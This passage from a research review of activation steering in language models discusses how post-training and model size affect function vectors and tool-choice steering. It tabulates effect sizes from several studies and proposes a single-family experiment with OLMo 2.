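Post-training could help by making later layers respond more strongly to a vector, or by making the vector itself better. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) separates the two by building function vectors from written instructions in post-trained models and adding them to the matching base models. Three base models became almost as accurate as their post-trained versions under the same steering, though the smaller Llama 3.2 models, which Meta made by distillation, hardly improved. In OLMo 2 7B, vectors from the base model's own response to instructions worked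 less well. A base model's later layers can evidently use a good vector, but the model produces one less readily because it hasn't learned to follow instructions.

This makes it more plausible that the larger models in the *Science* study, which also gets its vectors from instructions, scored higher partly because they followed the instructions better. Researchers could test this by taking the vectors for every model size from ordinary text that shows the concept instead of from instructions.

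Post-training may also affect how models respond to steering. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) steered models' choice of which external tool to use. At the last layer used for steering, the directions in post-trained models lined up with the output direction of the tool's name 1.5 to 1.9 times as closely as those in base models. Replacing the activation also changed the output scores more in post-trained models. Steering failed in a base model with 270 million parameters even though it had more SAE features specific to tools than its post-trained version, so having these features was not enough to control the choice.

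### How large is the effect of size by comparison?

Each row of this table uses its own scale, so the numbers can be compared across a row but not down a column. The target column shows the difference between the best and worst group or behaviour, and the other columns show the difference between averages.

| Test and scale | Target | Method | Training | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 concepts, points out of 100 (Davarmanesh and colleagues) | 89 with the original token, 5 with the best method | 46 | 8 to 11 | 5 to 22 |
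| CAA in Llama 2, change in probability (Panickssery and colleagues) | 0.63 in 7B, 0.34 in 13B | – | – | 0.17 |
| Auto Steer, points of accuracy lost (Sprejer and colleagues) | At least 37 in 8B | 20 in 8B, 14 in 70B | – | 6 |
| 50 behaviours, points out of 100 (Bas and Novak) | 39 | 2 to 38 | – | – |
| SteerEval, score out of 4 (Xu and colleagues) | 2.5 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 1.3 | – | – |
| ASTEER, points of success rate (Fan and colleagues) | 6 to 17 | 1 to 8 | – | – |
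| Function vectors, accuracy (*Steerable but Not Decodable*) | – | – | 0.07 to 0.21 | – |

In the first row, the training figure compares Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and the size figure compares the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. The method figures for Auto Steer and the 50 behaviours compare steering with prompting. The method figure for SteerEval compares the weakest and strongest activation methods on SteerEval's broadest targets.

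In all three tests that include size, the gap between the easiest and hardest targets can exceed the effect of size, but this is not a reason to dismiss size. The comparison exaggerates how much targets matter relative to size, because a gap between extremes grows as researchers test more targets, while the size figure compares two averages. For the Llama 2 results, a fairer measure is the standard deviation across the seven behaviours, which is 0.21 in the 7B model; the drop between 7B and 13B is nearly as large, at 0.17. In the 512-concept test, the best method for the 8B model almost removed the differences between its concept classes, but left a gap of up to 22 points between the two model sizes.

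The blank cells are harder to fill from existing work. None of these tests both varies size and compares base with post-trained models using the same vectors and scoring. SteerEval and ASTEER have the most careful breakdowns by target, but each uses models of nearly the same size. Tan and colleagues measure a slope in raw answer scores, which can't be converted into a judge's rating of free text, and a 20-fold difference in α can't be converted into either. Researchers could measure the effects of target, method, training and size on one scale with a single family that has base and post-trained models at several sizes, such as OLMo 2, if they used the same targets and at least two methods, and tuned the strength for each model.
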